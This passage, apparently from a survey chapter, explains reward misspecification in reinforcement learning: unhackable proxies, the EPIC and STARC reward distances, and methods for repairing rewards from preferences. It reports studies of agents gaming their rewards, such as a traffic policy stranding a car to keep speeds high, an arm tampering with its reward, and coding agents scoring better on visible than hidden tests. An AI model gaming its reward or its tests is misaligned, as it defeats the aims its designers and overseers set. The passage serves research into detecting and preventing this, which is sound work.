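4. The two values of q must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

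For the arm, stacking the brick is the best policy and dropping it is the worst. A mixture of the two stacks the brick with probability q and drops it otherwise. Holding the brick is worth the same as the mixture with q = 0 under the true reward, but the mixture with q = 0.43 under the training reward. For any q between those values, the true reward ranks the mixture above holding, while the training reward ranks it below. The arm therefore had to succeed in more than 43 per cent of its attempts before trying to stack earned more training reward than holding on.

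The only exceptions are two trivial kinds of pair, those in which the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and those in which one reward gives every policy the same return.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved the same result for policies that cannot remember a random choice made at the start of an episode, which include most robot policies. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If the policy can vary these frequencies slightly in every direction, two rewards that never disagree must be equivalent. The result still holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness, because the frequencies can still vary slightly.

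If the policies are limited to a finite list, and at least two of them have different action frequencies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The two policies tie at that point, which doesn't count as a reversal.

The cleaning robot's two-room proxy is safe for this reason, but only if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Suppose instead that it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. Its average return is then 0.5 under both rewards. Switching to always cleaning the kitchen raises the true return to 1 but lowers the proxy return to 0.

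The definition is too strict to use as a test of whether a reward is acceptable, since nearly every shaped reward would fail, including those that have trained good robots. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies on which the rewards disagree. They also point out that some disagreements are harmless. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so its reward doesn't need to account for the value of doing so.

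### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because rescaling and potential-based shaping change the numbers but not the best policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes these differences before comparing the rewards and doesn't require training a policy.

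The first step removes shaping by replacing the reward for moving from state s to s′ with action a by

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If the designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first two terms in the brackets subtract it again, and the third cancels what is left over.

The second step draws a broad sample of transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores their scale. The distance is

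√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the plain correlation is enough to compare two rewards when both depend only on the state the robot reaches. Suppose a sample for the brick arm contains four equally common states: far from the brick, beside it, holding it at the site, and stacked. The training reward gives 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1, and the true reward gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is 0.88 and the distance is 0.24. If the training reward instead gave 1 for holding and 0.9 for stacking, the distance would be 0.50.

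The distance depends on which states are sampled. If the arm were holding the brick in seven of every ten samples, and the other three states appeared once each, the distance for the original reward would rise from 0.24 to 0.38. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results across a range of samples in their tests, but a designer still has to choose a sample.

They also proved a limit on regret, here the true return lost by using the best policy for the wrong reward. The regret is at most

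16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often any particular transition occurs under the best policies than in the sample. The limit is loose. For a reward that is always 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so even when K is 1, its minimum, the formula is informative only if the distance is below 1/8.

### What STARC changes

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC can treat rewards as different even when they rank every policy identically. Suppose that releasing the brick produces a stack half the time. One reward gives 1 for a stack and 0 for a fall, while another gives 0.5 either way. Letting go earns 0.5 on average under both, so they rank policies the same way, but EPIC treats them as different.

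STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances calculated in three steps:

1. Average the reward for each action over the states it can lead to, and remove shaping. One way is to subtract the return that a fixed policy, such as random movement, would earn from the current state, and add γ times its return from the next state.
2. Divide the adjusted reward by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

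The distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one means a large loss is possible. Unlike EPIC, which was designed not to depend on how the environment behaves, STARC does depend on it, so a designer who changes the gripper or the table has to measure the distance again.

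Skalse, Farnik and colleagues compared STARC and EPIC distances with actual regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. When both used the same formulas for size and distance, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. With the best formulas for each, the correlations were 0.873 and 0.830, so part of EPIC's disadvantage in the first comparison came from the shared formulas.

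### Seven rewards for a simulated arm

They also tried STARC on the simulated Reacher arm. They defined seven rewards and reported the estimated distance from the original reward for four of them. The exact distances below follow from the definitions. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

| Reward | Definition | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Minus the distance to the target and the squared action | 0 | – |
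| Potential-shaped | Original plus random potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second peak | Original plus a weaker pull towards a second target | Not known, but should be small | 1.26 |
| Random | Random weights on the arm's state and action | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative | Original with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |
| Changed only where impossible | Original for moves the arm can make, random for others | 0 | Not reported |
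| Narrow peak | High only close to the target | Not known | Not reported |

The four estimates are in the expected order, but their sizes are badly off. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues suggest that noise makes the distances too large. That fits the estimate for the potential-shaped reward, but not the one for the negative reward, which is too small. Independent errors in the two adjusted rewards would explain both, because such errors make any two rewards look less related and so move every distance towards 1.41.

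A designer could use such estimates to rank several candidate rewards, but not as a pass mark, since a reward equivalent to the original scored 0.90.

### When there is no true reward to compare with

Both distances need a second reward for comparison, and Gleave and colleagues note that a designer rarely has the true one outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways, because they think a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. But different models can make the same mistake. Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores to a robot that opened the wrong drawer, so a designer who relied on their agreement would have been misled.

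For a task with a clear goal, a person could label a sample of states as finished or unfinished and measure how well the labels correlate with the reward. A designer can also compare two versions of a reward, for example to check that a rewrite added only shaping.

For a learned reward, researchers usually measure error on held-out data instead. This has the same weakness as a high score on ranked trajectories, because training a policy on the reward can produce behaviour absent from that data. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a learned reward with low error can still yield a poor policy.

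Suppose a learned reward is correct on 99 per cent of recorded steps and 1 too high on the rest, where the gripper is at an unusual angle. The average error is 0.01, but a policy that holds the gripper at that angle for a whole 100-step episode collects 100 in excess reward. In EPIC's formula, K would be at least 100 for this policy, so the guarantee would be at least 100 times weaker.

### Do stronger agents exploit flaws more?

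Krakovna and colleagues observed that a stronger algorithm is more likely to find such loopholes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the standard early test of this idea, now mainly of historical interest, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the policy network and, in some tasks, the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

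Stronger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true return fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly as behaviour changed. In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average journey time, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disruption. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

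Proxy and true returns were still positively correlated in most cases, so a designer could not have relied on correlation as a warning. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Riverraid was an exception to this pattern, since larger networks both flew better and scored more points. The insulin case also depends on whose aim counts as the true reward. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, while a later study of the same task swapped the two.

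Newer evidence from AI coding agents suggests the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. This result may not apply to robot policies trained in the basic way, because they have only the reward to guide them, while coding agents can read a specification and infer what its author wanted.

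Training can readily find a flaw in a reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added a region to the Reacher task where the arm could tamper with its reward. Random movement was unlikely to reveal this flaw, but TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently found it once an episode's target fell inside the region.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes reward flaws that nobody introduced deliberately. When Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation from a simulated humanoid's reward, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. This policy scored better than the corrected one on the usual statistics, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8 per cent of cases against 5.3. Bora fixed the problem by giving the waist a target angle and rewarding the robot for matching it.

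The same humanoid crept forward when told to stand still. Its speed reward was a bell-shaped curve, almost flat near the commanded speed, so drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 85 per cent of the maximum. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The two robot studies didn't compare weaker agents with stronger ones, so they don't test the trend Pan and colleagues reported.

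### Repairing a reward from preferences

Bora found each flaw by inspecting the robot and then rewrote the reward by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the rewriting. Where the drawer-opening researchers repaired a reward by changing its input images, this method keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction g for each transition:

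repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

It also needs a reference policy, which can be a simple or mediocre controller. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which trajectory is better in each pair.
4. Fit g, a neural network, to all the choices so far, and repeat.

The choices alone don't determine where the correction should go. In an earlier example, an arm that hovered beside a cube earned 84, while a script that placed the cube earned 34. A person would choose the script. The correction could fix the ranking by adding more than 50 to the script's return or by subtracting more than 50 from the hovering arm's.

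The method tends to lower rewards rather than raise them. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, fitting penalises any correction to the better one, so it mainly lowers the reward for the worse one. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair correctly, fitting penalises corrections to both. This suits rewards that are too high for some behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common flaw. The penalties weaken as data accumulate, so the method can also raise a reward that is too low.

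These penalties apply to the total correction over a trajectory. To find the faulty transitions, the network has to learn which steps are common in rejected trajectories and rare in preferred ones. The reference policy helps by supplying behaviour without the fault.

### What the method guarantees and how it performed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, for a version of their method with extra exploration, total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The version they tested omits the extra exploration and guarantees only that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. In the terms of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, the repaired and true rewards are then unhackable on the set containing just those two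 policies.

Even this guarantee assumes error-free choices based on how far each trajectory falls short of the best possible. In the experiments, a program simulated the choices from true returns with some randomness, so the choices did not meet the proof's conditions.

The tests used four tasks, none involving a robot arm: the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks (this time with health as the true aim of insulin treatment) and a grid where an agent waters tomatoes. After two corrections, the repaired rewards led to better policies than every alternative in three tasks, but in traffic control they only matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, the method had equalled or beaten every alternative in all four, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Each result is an average of three training runs.

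The tomato task shows why learning a reward from scratch can need so much data. The true reward gave credit only for the first visit to each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch still gave credit each time the agent entered a square with a tomato, because trajectories with more such visits had always won their comparisons. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato.

The repair method needed between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round, depending on the task, so the researchers simulated them. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process, so the reward still had some exploitable errors.

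Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested a simpler correction on physical robots. Their method also adds a learned term to an existing reward, but it omits both the penalties that direct the correction and the comparisons with a reference policy. In three sets of manipulation experiments, the robots reached high success rates faster with this method than with the preference-learning method it builds on.

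The same approach did poorly in the tomato task. The hand-written reward sent the agent to a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered, so comparing the agent's own trajectories gave information only about the plants along that route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the simpler correction works on robot arms because the original rewards already get them close to completing the task. If an arm hovers beside its cube, the designer would probably need to add a reference trajectory in which the arm places the cube.
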